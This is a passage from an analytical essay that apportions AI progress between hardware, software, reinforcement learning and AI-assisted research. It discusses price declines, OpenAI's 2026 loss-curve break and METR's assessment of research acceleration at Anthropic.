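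His argument that such gains have a ceiling is stronger. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a company at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 on the same chips. Engineers have to keep optimising because the chips and clusters keep changing, but much of that work only keeps utilisation from falling.

### Low-precision training

Shorter number formats can lead to the same mistake. In another of Byrnes's examples, a company buys chips that support a shorter format, its staff adapt the training software to use it, and the cost falls 1.3-fold. The staff may record this gain as a software improvement, while an outsider looking at the chip's specifications would record it as a hardware improvement. Anyone who multiplies the two figures counts the gain twice.

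One response is to give number formats their own category. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, splits efficiency into four factors:

efficiency ≈ silicon × number format × architecture × systems

"Systems" covers the software that keeps chips busy. Lu calls the split "only heuristic" because the factors interact strongly. A separate category prevents double counting, but it does not show how much of the gain from shorter numbers is due to chip designers and how much to programmers.

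The GPT-2 comparison largely avoids this problem because both the TPU v3 and the H100 multiply 16-bit numbers. Using the H100's 8-bit peak speed, which is twice as high, would double the hardware factor to 12.6 without making the run cheaper. The software would appear to use the chip half as efficiently. When Karpathy switched parts of nanochat to 8 bits in February 2026, training time fell by only about 4%. A chip's peak speed in a new format can therefore greatly overstate the gain for a small training run.

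### Saving time but not FLOP

FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the FLOP the model needs. Byrnes mentions a threefold speedup in some setups, while Sanderson and colleagues found a speedup of about 1.5-fold in their test.

Whether this counts as software progress depends on the unit. Someone who measures progress in FLOP finds no gain at all, while someone who measures it in dollars or chip-hours finds the full speedup. The speedup appears as higher utilisation:

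utilisation = FLOP the model needs ÷ (seconds taken × the chip's peak FLOP per second)

If FlashAttention shortens a 10-hour run at 30% utilisation to 6 hours 40 minutes, utilisation rises to 45%. An analyst who credits FlashAttention with a 1.5-fold saving must calculate the remaining factors at 30%, because using 45% would count the saving twice. Byrnes avoids this double counting by calculating the hardware factor from peak speeds and putting FlashAttention under optimisation.

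### When two causes need each other

Logarithmic shares no longer settle the matter when one improvement works only in combination with another. Suppose a company has a new chip with 8-bit circuits and new training code that uses them. The table gives invented costs for the same training run:

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | $100 | $80 |
| New code | $100 | $40 |

The new code saves nothing on the old chip, which has no 8-bit circuits. Together, the new chip and the code cut the cost from $100 to $40, a factor of 2.5. If the chip is counted first, it cuts the cost to $80, a factor of 1.25, and the code then contributes a factor of 2. If the code is counted first, it contributes nothing and the chip accounts for the whole factor of 2.5.

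Shapley values, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers, average the shares over both orders:

| Order | Chip's share | Code's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip first | 24% | 76% |
| Code first | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 62% | 38% |

Averaging the logarithms gives a factor of 1.77 for the chip and 1.41 for the code, which multiply to 2.5. The shares always add up to 100% and don't depend on the order in which the causes are considered.

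However, the average only divides credit between the causes and does not predict what would happen if just one of them changed. A company that could not buy the new chip would save nothing by writing the new code, even though the code's average share is 38%. For questions about export controls or chip shortages, the four costs in the first table are more useful than the shares.

nanochat contains a real combination of this kind. Three of every four layers compare each token with only about the previous 1,000 tokens, which reduces the arithmetic. Karpathy credits FlashAttention 3 with making this efficient, and nanochat uses FlashAttention 3 only on chips of the H100's generation, falling back on other code elsewhere. The full saving therefore requires an algorithm, an optimised program and a recent chip.

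Calculating Shapley values for all four of Byrnes's causes would require 16 training costs, one for every combination of old and new hardware, algorithms, optimisation and data. One would be the cost of training a 2019 design on 2026 text, using unoptimised code on TPU v3s. Nobody has published all 16, so the 28% share for hardware depends on the assumption that the four causes act independently.

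### The falling price of running a model

People who use AI models pay for running them, usually at a price per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged, then fitted this formula:

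ln(price of the test) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

For models with the same score, the price is multiplied by e^(−c) each year. The main estimates cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. To remove the effect of falling profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues refitted the formula to open models alone. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the chips. They then divided the resulting yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware.

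The next table repeats the calculation for a test of PhD-level science and a test of competition mathematics, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Yearly factor | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Fall in price, open models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Part due to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to hardware | 1.3 | 1.3 |
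| Part due to algorithms and data | 3.5 | 3.6 |

For the last row, Gundlach and colleagues report 3.2 and 3.3, which they round to 3. Their values differ from the table's because they treat the hardware trend as a 30% yearly fall in cost, a factor of 1.43, while the source they cite found a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. With either factor, algorithms and data contributed much more than hardware. At 1.3, hardware's logarithmic share is 16% for science and 11% for mathematics.

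The factor of 3 applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open models, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall. The hardware factor of 1.3 covers only peak arithmetic, and Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than arithmetic capacity, so hardware may account for more of the fall than 1.3 suggests.

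"Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause, because small models learn from ever better large ones and reach scores that once required a large model.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report a faster fall in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

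The 13-fold annual fall in price reflects cheaper chips, better software, distillation and lower profit margins, which Roodman and Bye do not separate. If hardware improved 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, it accounts for 10% to 16% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Falling margins may explain some of the rest. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

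*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much lower rate for the wider market. Its index uses about 21,000 advertised prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality.

| Source | Price measured | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a test score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal quality, many providers | 2-fold |
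| Zhu | Price per token of the same model | 1.1-fold |

Buyers benefit from the higher rates if they always switch to the best offer, but save little if they stay with the same model. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the twofold rate by a factor of about 1.6, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

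Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a test cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because such models were larger or reasoned for longer. At a fixed test cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. It attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. For companies that rented their chips that year, higher rental prices raised the cost of running a model, so better software and thinner margins must account for the entire fall in token prices and also offset the higher rental prices.

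## What explains the gains of frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Prices fall for abilities that some model already has. New abilities usually appear first in frontier models, the most capable of their time, and these have improved faster since 2024 than before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some of the models that raised the record score.

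| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew 90% faster than in the previous two years. In September 2026, it estimated growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports the score for Fable 5.2 and gives the previous record as 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

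The record rose 20 points in the year to November 2026, more than the trend predicts. Some of that rise may be measurement error, since the interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 152 to 158.

Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, without speeding up in the same way. The models with the most compute were not always the best. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released by February 2025, scored 137, while o3-mini, a small model released a month earlier, scored 141. Grok 4 had a much larger training run than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower.

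### Higher scores at the same loss

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the 2024 acceleration. After pretraining, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method to teach models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

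Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers, so they may overstate progress in other skills.

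Pretraining loss helps to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, developers measure it on the raw pretrained model, so later training does not affect it. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, gives the losses of several OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI:

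| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern, with three versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

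These gains still required chips, because a model has to generate a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning. In 2025, the forecast *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that developers were quickly scaling reinforcement learning up towards the size of pretraining. If so, part of the acceleration came from using more compute for a stage that most records of training compute leave out.

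### Smaller training runs and larger laboratories

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main cause of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is only about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If Anthropic's training runs had started at GPT-4's level and grown fivefold a year, a model released in March 2026 would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, at least 25 times as much as most Claude models took.

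The scores of Meta's Llama models show roughly how much a model gains from five times the compute when the methods stay the same. Llama 2's largest version used ten times as much compute as its smallest and scored 19 points higher on ECI. For Llama 3.1, about fifty times the compute added 12 points. At those rates, a fivefold increase adds 5 to 13 points, which would have raised GPT-4's score from 126 to between 131 and 139. Every model that set a record in 2026 scored above 154, more than 28 points higher than GPT-4, so for a Claude model under Kaplan's limit, more training compute explains less than half of the gain since GPT-4.

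Kaplan gives an upper limit, not a figure for each model, and the word "most" means that some models could exceed it. But if outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, studies that rely on their estimates have attributed gains from software to compute.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the claim about algorithms because training compute covers only the run that produces a model, while laboratories also use chips to test ideas and prepare training data. Epoch AI has estimated that a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released.

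Suppose a laboratory can afford 10²⁷ FLOP a year and uses a tenth of that for its final training run. Chips then become twice as cheap, and the laboratory spends all of the extra compute on experiments, which lead to a method that is twice as efficient:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (FLOP) | 10 × 10²⁶ | 20 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 19 × 10²⁶ |
| Final training run (FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
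| Software efficiency | 1 | 2 |
| Effective compute of the final run (FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Someone who knows only the size of the final training run would credit the whole improvement to software, even though cheaper chips made the experiments behind it affordable. How often this happens depends on whether researchers lack chips or good ideas.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of the training data. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

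loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, a research group that tests the abilities of frontier models. It fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.09 in the four years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

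The sharp break could partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, which could distort the earlier slope but would not explain a break in 2026.

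OpenAI's choice of which models to release also affects the curve. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 then reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a bigger model from early 2025. The fall from roughly 0.90 to 0.876 therefore only regained a level OpenAI had already reached. This was about a fifth of the total fall since February 2026, and the rest was new progress.

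### Old research, bigger runs or new methods

One explanation is that OpenAI applied a backlog of research all at once. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that this should be the default explanation and that METR was wrong to leave it out of its report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break. gw added that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years.

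gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated ideas and then scale up, perhaps in several overlapping runs. gw says this would have required no new kind of research, but does not claim to know that it happened.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which considers an agreement among laboratories not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in a frontier model, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. A laboratory that fails to scale up for two years builds up unused ideas in much the same way.

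Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce this difference. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared, and only roughly.

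A backlog of ideas and a delayed increase in scale are separate causes, even if OpenAI applied both in the same models. The size of the fall gives a rough idea of what they had to achieve together. Suppose OpenAI's loss responds to compute as it did for the modern Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the removable part of the loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.093. If E is the loss that no model can remove, a fall from 0.900 to 0.783 requires effective compute to grow by a factor of:

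((0.900 − E) ÷ (0.783 − E))^(1 ÷ 0.093)

The factor is 4.5 if E is zero and 41 if E is 0.5, though the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on different text. Bigger training runs, better methods or both could account for it, but we can't tell from loss alone how much each contributed.

Newly invented methods are a third possible explanation. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast does not show that new methods caused the break in 2026.

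### The chips behind the 2026 models

New chips could also have helped OpenAI scale up. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they can work almost as one machine, while earlier servers usually connected eight. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that these systems would help reinforcement learning more than pretraining. Generating long answers requires a lot of fast memory, which the 72 connected GPUs can share.

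Blackwell came too late to explain the 2024 acceleration. OpenAI released o1-preview while Nvidia's H100 was still dominant. According to the same forecast, even Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5, both from mid-2025, had probably not used Blackwell systems.

The timing of new hardware fits the gains better in 2026. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a version of GPT-5.3 for programming, and said it had trained the model on Blackwell-based GB200 NVL72 systems. OpenAI's loss began to improve with GPT-5.3, and METR places the break at the same model. However, OpenAI had listed the same systems among its training hardware when it announced GPT-5.2 two months earlier, and that model's loss was no better than GPT-4's. Access to Blackwell was therefore not enough by itself to improve the loss.

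A Blackwell B200 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. If OpenAI had replaced every H100 with a B200 between the two ends of the loss curve, and trained for equally long on the same number of chips, the faster chips would account, on a logarithmic scale, for about 55% of the 4.5-fold growth in effective compute, or 22% of the 41-fold growth. The real share is probably lower because OpenAI already had some Blackwell chips before the break.

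Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, so its progress does not depend on one manufacturer's release dates. The evidence that its gains followed a particular generation of chips is therefore weak.

### Why loss and test scores disagree

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in ECI or in its own index to match the February 2026 break in loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) uses METR's index to track skills relevant to AI research. The absence of a matching break in these test scores suggests that loss doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable.

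In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers proposed that two models with equally good pretraining can differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Under this explanation, test scores reflect both pretraining and this gain, because the tests behind the two indexes let models write at length, while loss reflects only pretraining.

In a note that had less review than its reports, METR hypothesizes that OpenAI's models improved steadily for different reasons at different times. On this account, loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the models learned to make much better use of long reasoning. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly, and gains from longer reasoning may have slowed enough to keep the overall trend fairly steady.

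The hypothesis fits the earlier comparison, in which o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. It also implies that researchers need both measures, because loss alone would show almost no progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, and test scores alone could fail to show a sudden improvement in pretraining. Kaplan warns that developers can change the loss by adjusting the mix of training text or the format of the evaluation.

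### How fast Anthropic has been improving

METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up its own development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data, including training compute, benchmark results for unreleased models, and staff interviews. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

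METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On AECI, the speedup was 1.9 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent pace at around 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

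METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Splitting a twofold speedup on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure:

speedup due to AI = 2^0.8 = 1.74

speedup due to everything else = 2^0.2 = 1.15

dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This rules out the most direct hardware explanation at Anthropic, that its training runs grew faster than before, but extra chips for experiments could still have had an effect.

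The increase in pace could also be a single jump at Mythos, a more capable class of model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, so it is probably larger. Mowshowitz accepts that the record of public models alone could be described as this jump with no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that description hard to defend and raises the estimated speedup from 1.7 to 1.9.

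dprkay redrew the data with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and found that progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. These fits suggest a real acceleration, but one that is smaller than METR's once the jump is counted separately.

The timing makes it harder to argue that AI caused most of the acceleration. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and their discoveries take months more to reach a finished model. dprkay notes that, because of this delay, the fit with a new slope from Mythos onwards works only if the acceleration began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, but METR dates the start of the acceleration earlier. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Davidson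 (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic removed from the report.

OpenAI's data also give some reason for doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers used about ten times as many AI tokens in November as in July and changed far more code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI were doubling the pace of research, one might expect more experiments. The plateau could mean that AI speeds up only the writing of code, that researchers choose better or larger experiments, or that OpenAI lacks the chips to run more, in which case hardware would be limiting how much AI can speed up research.

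### Reinforcement learning at two laboratories

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, proposes that reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's 2024 acceleration and the one METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistants for OpenAI's change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

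Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test. The table gives the average growth in ECI between pairs of models. It uses a score of about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra because that model roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

| Laboratory | First model | Last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 24 |
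| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 25 |

Anthropic's growth doubled when nostalgebraist says it did. But OpenAI also seems to have sped up again in 2026. The late arrival of reinforcement learning at Anthropic can't explain OpenAI's speedup, but a backlog of pretraining research at OpenAI or help from AI could.

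The second acceleration at OpenAI is uncertain, since METR saw no break in the overall ECI trend in early 2026. Each rate depends on only two models whose scores could be wrong by several points, and Epoch AI may have revised the older scores since 2025. The 7-point rise between two versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss also suggests that Anthropic was already benefiting from reinforcement learning by February 2025, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

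### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different results for the models of 2027:

| Main cause | Pretraining loss | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at OpenAI | OpenAI's fall slows once it has used the old ideas | OpenAI's gains slow unless reinforcement learning makes up the difference |
| Delayed increase in scale | Falls quickly only while training runs keep growing quickly | Gains follow spending on compute |
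| New chips | Falls in steps as laboratories adopt new generations, such as Nvidia's Rubin | Gains are largest soon after new chips arrive |
| New methods found by people | Falls irregularly, depending on discoveries | Gains vary between laboratories |
| Reinforcement learning | Changes little | Anthropic keeps its new pace but does not speed up again |
| AI-assisted research | Falls faster and faster at several laboratories | Gains keep accelerating, even if compute growth does not |

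Reinforcement learning might also run out of room to grow, because its share of a laboratory's training compute cannot double again once it takes up most of that compute. dprkay suspects laboratories may already have reached this point. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that if the extra growth stopped, its lasting effect would be to bring the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

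Lifland and colleagues think AI-assisted research will have much larger effects. They predict that a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even assuming that progress only continues at its recent pace, their simplest calculation reaches that point by the end of the year. METR's result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 at under 4%.

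Davidson also expects faster progress, but considers a shortage of compute for experiments very plausible. Anthropic's progress became roughly twice as fast while its training compute kept growing at the same rate. This is evidence against the view that more research labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

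Progress with a fixed supply of chips would be a harder test of AI-assisted research. If many improvements appear only at larger scale, as some of the experiments on language models suggest, Anthropic's steady growth in compute may have made the AI-assisted discoveries possible. In that case, automated researchers could work much faster than people and still have to wait for more chips before their best ideas worked.
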